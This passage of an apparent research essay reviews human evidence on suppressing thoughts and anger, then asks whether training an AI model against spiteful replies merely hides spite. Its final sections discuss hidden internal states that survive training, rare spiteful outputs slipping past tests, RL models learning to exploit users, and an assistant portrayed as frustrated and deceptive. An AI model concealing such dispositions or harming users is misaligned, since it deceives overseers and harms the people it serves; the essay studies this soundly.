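Right after training, participants recalled fewer details of suppressed events than of baseline events, and found the suppressed events less vivid and less upsetting. Mamat and Anderson then looked for individuals who had got worse, since the average could have hidden them. Of the 61 people who suppressed fears, six found those fears more vivid than before training, but five found their baseline fears more vivid. Fifteen reported more anxiety about suppressed fears, and fifteen about baseline fears. People who began with more intense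 fears were no more likely to rebound.

Three months later, people recalled the suppressed events as well as the baseline ones, which they had left alone, and the suppressed events were no less vivid. Fourteen people found their suppressed fears more vivid than before training, while 21 found their baseline fears more vivid. Mamat and Anderson rightly did not count this as a rebound, because the suppressed fears had returned to the baseline level without exceeding it. The earlier table of invented counts illustrates this distinction.

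Right after training, mental health had improved more in people who had suppressed fears than in people who had suppressed neutral events, but the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.045). By three months the difference had disappeared overall, although fear suppressors who had begun with high anxiety or symptoms of post-traumatic stress still tended to improve more.

The study cannot exclude a very small rebound. With 120 participants, an effect the size of Wang's uncorrected estimate could easily go undetected. The outcomes are self-reports from people who had spent three days practising with an experimenter on a video call and may have wanted the training to work. But a large rebound should have shown up in the memory tests, the ratings or the follow-up, and it did not. Unlike the white bear experiments, this study left weeks for suppressed thoughts to come back stronger. Most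 participants kept suppressing during that time without being asked to, and 82% said they had used the technique on the fears they had trained with.

### Does naming the forbidden thought cause the trouble?

White bear participants avoid one thought for several minutes and report lapses as they happen, while think/no-think participants avoid a dozen or so words for a few seconds each and then take a memory test. Anderson and Huddleston think suppression fails in the white bear task because of a less obvious difference, which is that the instruction names the thought to be avoided. To obey, a person must remember not to think of a white bear, and remembering that requires thinking of one. In the think/no-think task, the experimenter tells participants to avoid the word paired with BEACH, but never mentions that the word is Africa.

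Mamat and Anderson make a similar argument. They contrast remembering which thought is forbidden and watching for it with stopping a reminder from bringing the thought to mind, and suggest that the second is closer to how people suppress thoughts in ordinary life. If a colleague insulted you in a meeting, seeing them in the corridor the next morning is a reminder. You don't need to recite a rule about the meeting to turn your mind to something else.

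Niczyporuk accepts that naming a thought strongly activates it, but she denies that this makes the white bear task a bad test, because people troubled by intrusive thoughts often know exactly which thought they want to avoid. She also argues that naming a thought doesn't always prevent suppression. White bear participants keep the bear out of mind fairly well during suppression, even though the instruction names it. In the think/no-think task, the forbidden word sometimes comes to mind anyway, and these intrusions seem to trigger the forgetting, even though people then know exactly what they are avoiding.

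Her second point is stronger. The first relies heavily on comparisons with people who were trying to think of the bear, and people suppressing the thought could have fewer bear thoughts than that group but still more than people who had never heard about bears. The fear training also supports her. Its participants had written out their own fears and had to recognise each one before suppressing it, so they knew what they were avoiding, and no rebound followed. A direct test would give everyone the same target thought and task, but name the thought for half of them and only hint at it through a reminder for the other half.

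Even if Anderson and Huddleston are right, naming the thought would explain why suppression is hard while people are following the instruction. It gives less reason to expect a rebound afterwards, when they no longer have to remember it.

### What can safely be said about people

Many clinicians believe that suppression is harmful, and much of their evidence comes from questionnaires. People with depression, anxiety, OCD and post-traumatic stress score higher on the most common one, the White Bear Suppression Inventory. But only some of its items are about trying to suppress thoughts. Others are about having unwanted thoughts, which is close to measuring the disorders themselves. Niczyporuk reports that when researchers separate the two kinds of item, the suppression items usually show no link with psychological problems. People who have more intrusive thoughts also have more reason to suppress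 them, so even a clear correlation would not show whether suppression causes intrusive thoughts or results from them.

These findings don't show that suppression is a good treatment. People with post-traumatic stress or OCD often try hard to suppress their thoughts and fail, and therapies in which patients face those thoughts have a strong record. The white bear experiments mostly tested healthy volunteers suppressing harmless thoughts, so they give little reason to expect people with severe flashbacks to do as well.

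The best supported finding is that healthy people can usually suppress a thought for a few minutes if they have nothing else to do. Holding a number in memory or working under time pressure makes this harder. It may also make the thought easier to trigger than it would be in someone trying to think it, although the evidence for this is seven results, mostly from indirect measures. When suppression ends, the thought may return more than it would have otherwise, but this effect, if it exists, is probably small, and psychologists have measured it mainly over minutes. There is even less evidence that suppressing a thought for longer makes it come back stronger months later.

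The insulted person from the earlier example can therefore expect to keep the meeting out of mind for much of the way home, though less well while also trying to remember a phone number. The evidence gives them no good reason to think the effort will leave them angrier the following week. These experiments don't show whether hiding the anger during the meeting affected it, because participants tried to keep a thought out of mind, not to hide what they felt.

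## Does hiding anger leave the anger intact?

Keeping a straight face through an insult changes what colleagues see. Psychologists also check whether it changes what the person reports feeling and their physiological arousal, using signs such as heart rate, sweating and finger temperature. The developer's tests of the spiteful assistant measure only expression.

In *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, Gross (1998) predicted something close to the everyday picture of "bottled-up" anger, in which hiding the feeling leaves it at full strength and strains the body. In Gross's model, an emotion begins when someone evaluates a situation, for example by taking a remark as an insult. The evaluation sets off tendencies to scowl, feel angry and become physically aroused. Reappraisal changes the evaluation, so it should weaken all of these. Expressive suppression only holds back the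 scowl once the emotion is under way, so the feeling should stay the same, and the effort of holding back should add to the arousal.

### Hiding reactions to films

Experimenters have mostly used films to test whether hiding an emotion leaves it intact, because everyone then faces the same provocation. The early films were disgusting, sad or funny rather than infuriating. In 1993, Gross and Levenson showed a disgusting film to 43 men and 42 women. Some just watched, while others tried to behave so that an observer would not know they felt anything. Those who hid their reactions showed less disgust but reported feeling no less of it. They moved less and their hearts slowed, but they blinked and sweated more. Sweating is one sign of activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action.

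Gross's 1998 experiment added reappraisal. After a film about the treatment of burns, 120 students watched a 64-second close-up of an arm amputation. Forty had no special instruction, 40 had to hide any feelings, and 40 had to reappraise by thinking about the technical side of the operation in a detached way, to try to feel nothing. The table shows how each group changed from its own resting level.

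| Change during the amputation film | Watched | Hid reactions | Reappraised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression: disgust, as observers rated it | 2.30 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Feeling: disgust, as students rated it | rose | rose about as much | rose less |
| Arousal: strength of the pulse in the finger | −3.25 | −6.08 | −2.70 |
| Arousal: skin conductance, a measure of sweating | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.13 |

Hiding reactions reduced the rise in visible disgust by about 85%, more than reappraisal did, but did not reliably change reported disgust. It also weakened the finger pulse almost twice as much as watching did. The pulse weakens when blood vessels in the fingers narrow, another sign of sympathetic activity. So far, these results fit the idea that hidden emotion stays bottled up.

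The timing fits it less well. Students who had to hide their reactions were already aroused before the film started. While they received their instructions, their finger pulse weakened by 4.13, against 0.13 in the students who would just watch. That gap of 4.0 was wider than the 2.8 gap during the film. The gap in sweating was also wider before the film, but the gap in finger temperature was much wider during it. Some of the extra arousal therefore came before the students had anything to hide, which suggests that nerves about the task, or effort, explain part of it.

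The effort of keeping still can't be the whole explanation either. In Gross and Levenson's *Hiding feelings* (1997), 180 women watched sad, neutral and amusing films, and half of them tried to hide their reactions. Hiding raised sympathetic arousal during the sad and amusing films but had no physiological effect during the neutral one. Suppression seems to raise arousal only when there is an emotion to hold back, or the prospect of one.

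Amusement was an exception in the same experiment. Women who hid their reactions reported less of it, both at the funny film and at the sad one, which had some amusing moments. Gross (2002) reviewed the early studies in *Emotion regulation* and found that hiding unpleasant emotions such as disgust, sadness or embarrassment did not noticeably change how much of them people reported, but hiding pleasant ones such as amusement or pride reduced it. Gross did not know why. Anger is usually unpleasant, so this pattern suggests that hidden anger would persist, but none of these experiments made people angry and asked them to hide it.

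"Did not noticeably change" also leaves room for a small change. With 40 students in each group, the amputation experiment would have missed a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations more often than not. Its results rule out the possibility that hiding disgust removes most of it, but hiding could still slightly reduce or increase it. The groups also overlapped in what they did. Students who reappraised said they had hidden feelings, and students who hid their reactions said they had tried not to feel, though each did so somewhat less than the other group. Gross adds in his review that people told to "just watch" are free to control their emotions however they like, and some probably do, which makes any strategy look weaker than it is.

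### What pooled experiments show

*Dealing With Feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) pooled 306 experimental comparisons of ways to control emotion. Effects are in standard deviations and are positive when the emotion moved in the intended direction. Suppressing the expression of an emotion had an effect of 0.32, suppressing the feeling itself −0.04, and suppressing thoughts about whatever caused it −0.12.

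The 0.32 for hiding an emotion averages over expression, feeling and arousal. *Emotion Regulation*, a textbook chapter from Penn State, reproduces the results separately for each outcome, but it groups suppression of expression, feeling and thoughts together as strategies that act late. These strategies had a large effect on behaviour (0.90), no significant effect on reported feelings, and a small effect on the body in the wrong direction (−0.19). Hiding an emotion probably appears to work largely because people can hide it when asked.

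The finding that suppression strains the body is the least secure of these results. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) analysed each bodily measure separately, using 68 studies with 4,474 healthy adults. Its figures for suppression can be used to compare Gross's 1998 experiment with the whole literature, which includes that experiment. A negative number means the measure fell during suppression.

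| Measure | Gross (1998) | All studies | 95% interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger temperature | −1.04 | −0.33 | −0.59 to −0.07 | 10 |
| Finger pulse strength | −0.60 | −0.11 | −0.49 to 0.27 | 9 |
| Skin conductance | 0.41 | 0.11 | −0.03 to 0.24 | 31 |
| Heart rate | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.23 to 0.05 | 29 |
| Average blood pressure | not measured | −0.34 | −0.55 to −0.12 | 6 |

On the three measures where Gross found signs of increased arousal, the pooled effects are in the same direction but a third to a sixth as large, and two are not significant. Colder fingers fit the idea that suppression arouses the body, while lower blood pressure does not. However, five of the six blood pressure results come from two research teams. Heart rate rose in some studies, fell in others, and stayed the same in Gross's. Study design also affected the results, and Zaehringer and colleagues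 attribute much of the inconsistency to a lack of standard methods.

The evidence does not support a general claim that hiding an unpleasant emotion puts the body under noticeable strain. It also does not show that suppression causes no strain, because most of these people were looking at pictures or films, and the strain may be greater when the emotion is stronger or the situation matters more.

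A more recent experiment with pictures, *Which emotion regulation strategy is efficient for whom?*, gives much the same result. Suppression cut expressions of negative emotion by 76% and reappraisal by 70%. Reappraisal also reduced negative feelings, but suppression left them almost unchanged. Heart rate fell slightly with both strategies, by less than half a beat per minute, and the two did not differ on any bodily measure.

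Later writers have sometimes described findings of no change in feeling as findings of an increase. Hofmann, Heering and colleagues (2009), in *How to Handle Anxiety*, state that suppression typically produces a paradoxical increase in the unwanted experience, and cite Gross's 1998 experiment among their evidence, but that experiment found no such increase. The Penn State chapter says that suppression increases self-reported negative emotions, but its own table shows no significant effect on feelings for the group of strategies that includes suppression.

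Some results suggest that suppression can help. *The Regulation of Induced Depression during a Frustrating Situation* reports that expressive suppression helped Chinese participants, so the effect may depend on how people have learned to treat displays of emotion. *Effects of Differential Strategies of Emotion Regulation*, which used pictures that provoke anxiety or sadness, found that reappraisal worked best but that suppression could also work if it was not limited to outward expression. This is hard to reconcile with Webb's average of −0.04 for suppressing a feeling. The difference may lie in the instructions, since someone told to push a feeling away can distract themselves or reappraise without calling it that.

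### When people are angry

Many experiments concern anger. Kanaya and Kawai (2025) found 76 articles on ways of regulating it. In *Anger and emotion regulation strategies*, Miu, Nechita and colleagues (2025) write that the wider literature uses a mixture of theories and measures, and that its findings have not always agreed. Much of it does not separate the effect of hiding anger from the effects of other strategies.

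Szasz, Szentagotai and Hofmann (2011) came closest to directly comparing strategies with the experiment in *The effect of emotion regulation strategies on anger*. They recruited students who already felt at least moderately angry and gave them a frustrating task. They told 24 to reappraise their anger, 24 to suppress it, and 25 to accept it, meaning to let the feeling be without trying to change it. Reappraisal reduced anger more than suppression or acceptance did, and students who reappraised kept going longer at the task.

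This shows that reappraisal leads to less anger than suppression does, but not that suppression leaves anger intact. All three groups received instructions, so there was no uninstructed group for comparison. Reappraisal could have led to less anger than suppression whether suppression lowered anger a little, raised it, or had no effect.

Hofmann's anxiety experiment has the same limitation, but it was larger and took fuller measurements. In it, 202 students gave an unprepared speech to a camera. The reappraisal group was told that the situation posed no threat and that they should recognise there was no reason to feel anxious. The suppression group was told to keep their feelings from showing, and the acceptance group to let their feelings run their course. During the speech, reported anxiety rose by about 7.0 points in the suppression group, 5.4 in the acceptance group and 4.5 in the reappraisal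 group. Over the whole session, the suppression group reported significantly more anxiety than the reappraisal group, but not significantly more than the acceptance group. The suppression group's heart rate also rose 1.5 to 2 beats per minute more than that of the other groups. Three minutes after the speech, the reappraisal group's anxiety was back to its starting level, while the suppression group's was still 1.6 points above.

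The slower recovery is what we would expect if hidden emotion stayed bottled up. But the experimenters reassured the reappraisal group, and not the others, that it was just an experiment with no negative consequences to worry about. Some of the difference may come from this reassurance rather than from the students reinterpreting the situation. The emotion was also anxiety, which may not behave like anger. A speaker who hides anxiety still has to face the camera, while a person who hides anger may prevent a fight that would have made everyone angrier.

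There is very little evidence on how the body responds to hidden anger. Zaehringer and colleagues list only two of the suppression studies they pooled as anger studies. In one, women who suppressed their reactions to an infuriating film had slightly faster heart rates than those who did not (0.25), a difference that could easily be chance. In the other, men who suppressed their reactions during a task designed to anger them had considerably lower skin conductance than the comparison group (−0.72). The first result leans towards more arousal and the second clearly towards less, though the studies used different measures.

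### Does suppressed anger surface later?

The strongest evidence that hiding anger makes it worse comes from experiments on pain. Quartana and Burns's *Painful consequences of anger suppression* (2007) starts from ironic process theory. If people monitor themselves for signs of anger in order to suppress it, angry thoughts and feelings should come to mind more easily afterwards and affect how they experience the next unpleasant event.

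To test this, Quartana and Burns had people do mental arithmetic, with or without harassment from the experimenter. They told some participants to suppress what they felt, told others to suppress what they showed, and gave the rest no instruction about their emotions. Everyone then kept a hand in painfully cold water (a cold-pressor task). Comparing people with and without harassment separates the effect of suppressing anger from the effect of following a suppression instruction while doing arithmetic.

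A companion paper by Quartana, Yoon and Burns, *Anger Suppression, Ironic Processes and Pain* (2007), reports two more experiments. In one, people who had suppressed their emotions while being provoked felt more pain from the cold water than people who had not. A later paper from this research programme, *Anger suppression predicts pain, emotional, and cardiovascular responses* (2010), describes the laboratory finding as an increase in both pain and anger at the pain.

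This goes beyond anger persisting. If hiding anger merely left it intact, people who were provoked and told to suppress it would be as angry when they put their hands in the water as people who were provoked and told nothing, and the two groups should feel about the same pain. A difference could mean that suppression made the anger more available, as ironic process theory says, or that the people who did not suppress had calmed down faster. It could also mean that suppression used up some capacity for tolerating discomfort, which would have little to do with anger.

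These findings call for caution because the experiments come from one overlapping group of researchers, who infer people's anger partly from how much cold water hurts. The researchers also rely on ironic process theory, which has mixed support. Meta-analyses of thought suppression find a small rebound, which may partly reflect publication bias. In the 2010 study, 47 people did a provoking speech task and then the cold-water test, and reported how much they had suppressed. Correlations with suppression are hard to interpret here because people whom the task made angrier had more to suppress.

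In *Anger inhibition and pain*, Burns, Quartana and Bruehl (2008) found that people who report on questionnaires that they tend to hold anger in do not reliably suffer more severe pain. They concluded, however, that suppressing anger during a provocation may increase pain later. Both findings can be right, because questionnaires may not accurately measure what people do when someone insults them.

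Gross traces the idea that hidden anger harms the body to the 1930s, when doctors interested in the psychological causes of illness linked chronically inhibited anger to high blood pressure. Experiments that last a few minutes cannot test that claim. They can only test the first step of the proposed mechanism, a rise in arousal each time someone suppresses an emotion. The pooled studies found that this rise was small and unreliable.

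### Letting the anger out

If hiding anger does not remove it, one might expect that expressing it would. The old idea of catharsis holds that anger builds up like pressure and that acting it out releases it.

In a 2002 experiment, the psychologist Brad Bushman angered students and then had some of them hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had angered them. Others hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and a control group did not hit it. All of them could then blast the person who had angered them with loud noise. Those who had thought about that person while hitting the bag felt angrier than the other two groups and gave the most aggressive blasts. The control group was the least aggressive.

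The experiment combined two parts of venting, acting aggressively and dwelling on the offence. Students who hit the bag while thinking about fitness were less angry than those who thought about their provoker, so dwelling on the offence seems to cause much of the harm. But the fitness group was still more aggressive than students who had not hit anything.

Sophie Kjærvik and Bushman later reviewed 154 studies with 10,186 participants, sorting activities by whether they raise or lower arousal (PsyPost, *Effective anger reduction techniques revealed in comprehensive review of 154 studies*). Activities that lower arousal, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations on average, while activities that raise it, such as jogging or hitting a bag, had almost no average effect (0.02).

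These results are also evidence against the pressure picture. If anger had to be released, vigorous activity should reduce it, and sitting still and breathing should not. The pattern suggests that anger depends partly on arousal and partly on continuing to think about the offence, and that it fades when both subside. People who hide their anger may therefore be no worse off than people who shout, provided that they also stop dwelling on the insult.

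Venting is different from telling someone that they have caused offence. Gross points out that an angry expression gives other people information. A colleague who can't see that a remark hurt may repeat it instead of apologising. This harms the relationship more than the suppressor, whether or not the anger persists. Gross's 2002 review also reports that suppression impaired people's memory of what happened while they were suppressing, and raised arousal in both them and the person they were talking to.

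In people, practicing aggression tends to keep anger going. So even if a developer worries that penalizing spiteful replies only hides the assistant's spite, the human evidence gives no reason to expect that allowing some of those replies would help.

### Changing the interpretation

Reappraisal is the strategy with the best evidence for reducing unpleasant feelings. In the amputation experiment, it lowered reported disgust by about half a standard deviation. Across the experiments Webb and colleagues pooled, strategies that change how people think about a situation reduced reported feelings by 0.45 standard deviations and emotional behaviour by 0.55. An earlier meta-analysis, *On the relative effectiveness of affect regulation strategies* (2009), found a larger overall effect of 0.65 for reappraisal, and also found that distraction worked well (0.46).

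The effect of reappraisal depends on what people reinterpret. Webb and colleagues found the smallest effect (0.23) when people reappraised their own emotional response, which for the insulted person would mean deciding that it is normal to be angry. The effect was larger (0.36) when people reinterpreted the event, for example by deciding that the colleague was exhausted, and largest (0.45) when they took a different perspective, such as that of an uninvolved observer.

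Reappraisal affects the body much less than it affects the feeling. Gross expected it to lower arousal, but found that people who reappraised were physiologically indistinguishable from those who simply watched. In the studies Zaehringer and colleagues pooled, reappraisal slowed the heart by less than a tenth of a standard deviation and had no significant effect on sweating. It did relax the muscle that furrows the brow (−0.32), but that is as much a sign of expression as of arousal. Hiding an emotion leaves the feeling intact and may increase arousal, whereas reappraisal weakens the feeling and leaves arousal roughly unchanged.

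Much of the evidence that reappraisal changes feelings comes from people's own reports. An experimenter who asks students to think about a film so that they feel nothing, and then asks how much they felt, has made the desired answer fairly clear. Gross replied to this objection in 2002 by citing an experiment that measured how strongly people blinked at a sudden loud noise, a reflex that gets stronger when someone is in a negative state. People who tried to reduce their negative emotions blinked less strongly. However, Zaehringer and colleagues classify this as an experiment in which people could choose their own strategy, so it shows that people can reduce an emotion on purpose but not that they did it by reappraisal. Activity in the muscle that furrows the brow is somewhat better evidence, because few people think to control that muscle, though they can.

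In the anger experiment by Szasz and colleagues, the students' longer persistence also supports their reports of being less angry. They could easily have reported less anger to please the experimenter, but staying at a frustrating task takes more effort.

Reappraisal also needs an interpretation the person can believe, and a comforting one may be false. Gross warned in 1998 that inflexible or unrealistic reappraisal could lead people to deny hazards at work or abusive tendencies in a partner, and so to stay when they should leave. Deciding that the colleague in the meeting was exhausted and meant nothing by the remark removes anger that had no good basis if that is true, but it removes a justified reason to complain if the colleague insults people regularly.

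## How does gradient-based training differ from a person's effort at suppression?

A person who hides anger from a colleague has to keep up the effort throughout the meeting and can give up at any moment. An assistant trained not to be spiteful makes no such effort with a hostile user, because training has already changed its weights, and those changes remain after training stops.

### The update rule

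Gradient-based training needs a loss, a number that is higher when the model does worse. For the spiteful assistant, the loss could be the probability of a spiteful reply to an insult. For every weight, the program works out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, written ∇*L*. The program then changes all the weights at once:

*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*

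The arrow means that the result replaces the old weights, and the learning rate *η* is a small number that sets the step size. A weight with a positive slope goes down, one with a negative slope goes up, and one that doesn't affect the loss stays the same. The program repeats this many times, usually with a new batch of examples each time.

In output-based training, the loss *L* depends only on what the model writes, but the gradient covers every weight that affects the reply, including those deep inside the network. A penalty on spiteful replies can therefore alter whatever produces them. Criticism between people doesn't work this way. If a manager tells someone off for scowling, that person has a reason to control their face, but the criticism doesn't adjust whatever made them angry.

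If a loss depends only on a model's outputs, it is the same for all internal arrangements that produce the same replies. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this in very simple networks. The simplest multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and has to return the input unchanged. Any two weights that multiply to 1 achieve this, such as 1 and 1 or 2 and 0.5, so all such pairs have the same loss. An idealised form of training, with infinitely small steps and no randomness, would stop at whichever pair it reached first.

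Real training takes finite steps on random batches. Arditi and colleagues found that it drifted through the possible solutions until it settled at 1 and 1 or at −1 and −1, where the gradients from single examples are smallest on average. In larger networks, changing the noise in the training data or rewriting each layer as a product of two made training settle on different arrangements. Training therefore favours some internal arrangements, but for reasons with no obvious connection to whether an arrangement contains spite.

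Two networks can produce the same output in very different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one evolved through open-ended search in an experiment called Picbreeder and the other produced by gradient-based training. The researchers could see how differently the two worked because each network draws only one image, which let them display what every neuron contributed. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces, which the network uses in different contexts. If a language model represents vengefulness this way, a penalty on spiteful replies to rude customers might not change the piece that handles quarrels with other AI agents. This is a guess based on networks that draw one picture each.

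### A worked example

A model with three weights is small enough to follow by hand. Let *x* be how insulting a message is, and consider only a message with *x* = 1. The model computes a hidden feature *h* = *wx*, which stands for whatever the insult provokes inside it. It then computes *z* = *vh* + *b* and turns this into a probability of a spiteful reply:

*p* = *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

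Suppose *w* = 1, *v* = 2 and *b* = 0 at the start. Then *h* = 1, *z* = 2 and *p* is about 0.88. The developer penalises this probability by making *p* itself the loss, which gives three slopes:

∂*L*/∂*v* = *p*(1 − *p*)*h*,  ∂*L*/∂*b* = *p*(1 − *p*),  ∂*L*/∂*w* = *p*(1 − *p*)*vx*

The result depends on whether *w* can change. The model may also use *h* to recognise that a user is angry, and training on that task may hold *w* at 1. In that case, only *v* and *b* can change. Their slopes are equal because *h* = 1, so they fall by the same amount. When *p* reaches 0.02, each has fallen by about 2.95, leaving *v* at about −0.95, *b* at about −2.95 and the hidden feature *h* unchanged.

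If *w* is free, it changes too. When *p* reaches 0.02, *w* is about −1.25, *v* is 2.14 and *b* is −1.22. The output weight *v* ends close to where it began, and most of the change is in the source. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which *w* is trained at a tenth of the speed of the other two weights.

| | *w* | *v* | *b* | Hidden feature *h* | Probability of spite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
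| Before training | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| *w* held by another task | 1 | −0.95 | −2.95 | 1 | 0.02 |
| *w* learns slowly | 0.81 | −0.74 | −3.30 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| *w* free | −1.25 | 2.14 | −1.22 | −1.25 | 0.02 |

A developer who looked only at replies to this message could not tell the last three rows apart.

The row with *w* held looks most like hidden anger, since the internal state is unchanged but no longer shows in the reply. But because *v* is now negative, *h* pushes away from spite, and a civil reply takes exactly as much arithmetic as a spiteful one did. The danger is that other parts of the model may also use *h*. If a separate weight connects *h* to how carefully the assistant checks a user's work, the penalty has not changed that connection.

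Training can change the source of the spite without removing it. As *w* falls from 1 to −1.25, it passes through zero, where the insult has no effect on *h*. The probability of spite is still 0.37 there, so training continues. By the end, *h* is negative but still varies with how insulting the message is. A probe fitted before training, which looks for a positive *h*, would no longer detect the feature, but a probe fitted after training would detect it easily. Researchers who want to know whether training removed a representation therefore need to refit their probes afterwards.

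Developers of real models can come close to either extreme by freezing everything except the last layer or by letting every weight change. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared the two methods on image classifiers. Training every weight gave better accuracy on images like those in the training set (85.1% against 82.9%) but worse accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image (59.3% against 66.2%). The paper attributes the worse accuracy to damage to the features learned in pretraining. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses a compromise like the third row of the table, in which the inner layers learn more slowly.

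The choice of layers to train also matters in language models. In *Gemma Needs Help*, training only layers 40 and above did little to reduce the model's despairing replies, whereas training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training every layer.

### The push fades as the behaviour becomes rare

All three slopes in the example contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0.105 at the start, rises to 0.25 when spiteful and civil replies are equally likely, then shrinks to 0.02 when *p* is 0.02 and to 0.002 when *p* is 0.002. Once spiteful replies are rare, the slopes are roughly proportional to the probability of a spiteful reply. With *w* held fixed and *η* = 0.1, training takes about 340 steps to reduce that probability from 0.88 to 0.02. Reducing it from 0.02 to 0.002 takes about 2,270 more, and each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before.

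*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning. The gradient on each option is proportional to the probability of choosing it, and the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks at best in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps. Adding a bonus for randomness makes training converge much faster, but to a policy that keeps some probability on every option. These results assume exact gradients, which makes the problem easier than in practice.

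In practice, the program usually has to estimate the gradient from replies the model happens to produce. If the assistant is spiteful once in 10,000 replies and the developer samples 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none is spiteful, in which case the penalty cannot reduce the spite. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) shows that this limit can also protect a model, because training that rewards harmful behaviour can only strengthen what the model already does. In one test environment, two base models with no safety training learned to exploit users harmfully, while chat models of the same size learned to do so little or not at all. Earlier training had made the chat models' harmful replies too rare to be reinforced.

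DPO does not depend on this kind of luck, because developers supply the pairs of replies in advance. But its gradient also becomes small once the model favours the civil reply by a wide enough margin.

Tests, like training, can miss rare behaviours. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample of *n* replies gives almost no information about behaviours much rarer than 1 in *n*. An assistant that is spiteful once in 100,000 insulting messages would pass a test of 1,000 such messages 99% of the time, but would still send about 100 spiteful replies over 10 million of them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that, with widespread use, improbable outputs can become certain to occur eventually.

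Training differs most from suppression as Wegner described it in that its corrections shrink as the behaviour becomes rarer, whereas his monitoring process keeps looking for the unwanted thought however rarely it appears. The spite that remains in the assistant is what training did not remove. Nothing is holding it back, so it does not increase when training ends. Later training could make it more common again, but only through a new change to the weights.

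### Which parts of human suppression have a counterpart?

The answer differs for training and for written instructions, so the table treats them separately.

| In a person | When developers train against spite | When a written instruction forbids spite |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (the operating process) | The weight updates, which the training program makes before anyone uses the model | The computation that turns the instruction into a civil reply, repeated for each reply |
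| Monitor | The reward model or the labelled pairs, which sit outside the model and play no part once training ends | Possibly a representation of spite that the model uses to check its wording |
| Cognitive load | None | Long or distracting text after the instruction |
| End of suppression | None when training stops. The nearest is later training on something else | Deleting the instruction |
| Bodily arousal | None | None |
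| Motive | The developer's | The motive of whoever wrote the instruction |

The row on load is the most likely to mislead. A standard language model does the same amount of calculation for each fragment of text, whether the question is easy or hard. Unlike a person's suppression, its trained civility does not draw on a reserve that a second task could use up. Unfamiliar or very complicated messages may still defeat the training, but a simpler explanation than load is that they differ from the training examples. *Don't Think of the White Bear* treats distractor text as a form of load, but it does so for instructions, where the distractor text comes between the prohibition and the reply.

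Emotion vectors are the closest thing a language model has to a feeling, but they are not much like arousal. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the emotion representations Anthropic found in Claude change what the model writes, but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way an emotion does in an animal. The model therefore has no equivalent of the cold fingers and sweating of Gross's students.

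The row on motive needs a qualification. A person hides anger for a reason, such as keeping a job, and that reason can lead them to hide other things too. The update rule gives the model no such reason, but a model that has learned to write about people with motives might portray the assistant as a character who has one.

### Three ways a parallel could still hold

Gradient-based training and a person's effort at suppression work differently, but they could still produce similar results. This might happen in at least three ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

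A model may have to detect spite in order to avoid it. This part of ironic process theory depends least on human attention, since anything that filters out a concept has to recognise it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* suggests that prompts can avoid the problem by giving the model a plan instead of a prohibition. Training that rewards civil replies may work similarly, as the red Volkswagen did by giving Wegner's students something definite to think about.

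Some indirect evidence suggests that recognising a bad behaviour helps a model avoid it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained models on text containing different amounts of toxic material. Models trained on more of it were better at classifying toxic text and represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts. They also wrote more toxic text at first, but methods for reducing toxicity worked better on them. Too much toxic material could reverse this benefit. If recognising a bad behaviour does help a model avoid it, a representation of spite that survives training need not be a failure. An assistant also needs that representation to tell a user that a draft email sounds vindictive.

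To test whether an assistant uses its representation of spite to avoid spite, researchers could subtract that representation from the activations while the assistant answers insults politely. If spiteful wording returns, the assistant was using the representation to avoid spite. Otherwise, the representation was probably a by-product. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* studied instructions and leaves this causal question open. Even if spiteful wording returned, that would show only that the model needs to detect spite. To match Wegner's prediction that suppression backfires, a model penalised for spite in training would have to represent spite more strongly, or produce more of it, than an otherwise identical model trained without the penalty.

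The second possibility is that the penalty changes only what the assistant displays, like a person keeping a straight face. In the worked example, this happens when another task keeps *w* from changing. It could also happen when developers train only the last layers, or when the gradient shrinks before it has changed the earlier layers much. Evidence for this would be a representation that responds to insults as strongly after training as before and still affects behaviour the developer did not penalise. For example, steering with it should change how carefully the assistant checks an insulting user's work. If the representation weakens along with the spiteful replies, even when researchers refit their probes, the comparison with a straight face fails for that model.

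A model trained on human text may also imitate people who suppress. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code when the prompts don't ask for it also come to express a wish to harm people. When the training prompts do ask for insecure code, the same code doesn't have this effect, because writing it suggests obedience instead of malice.

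*The Persona Selection Model* applies the same reasoning to emotion. If developers reward the Assistant for responding eagerly to aggressive users, the model might infer that the Assistant is frustrated and lying about it, and then portray it as more deceptive in general. This inference isn't inevitable, because human writing also includes many nurses, teachers and shop assistants who really aren't bothered by insults, and a civil reply fits them just as well.

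To support this explanation, experiments would have to show both that training against spite makes the assistant less honest about unrelated matters and that this effect shrinks when the training material makes clear that the Assistant is not bothered by insults. The second finding matters because a penalty could make a model less honest for other reasons, such as a reward model that prefers flattering replies.

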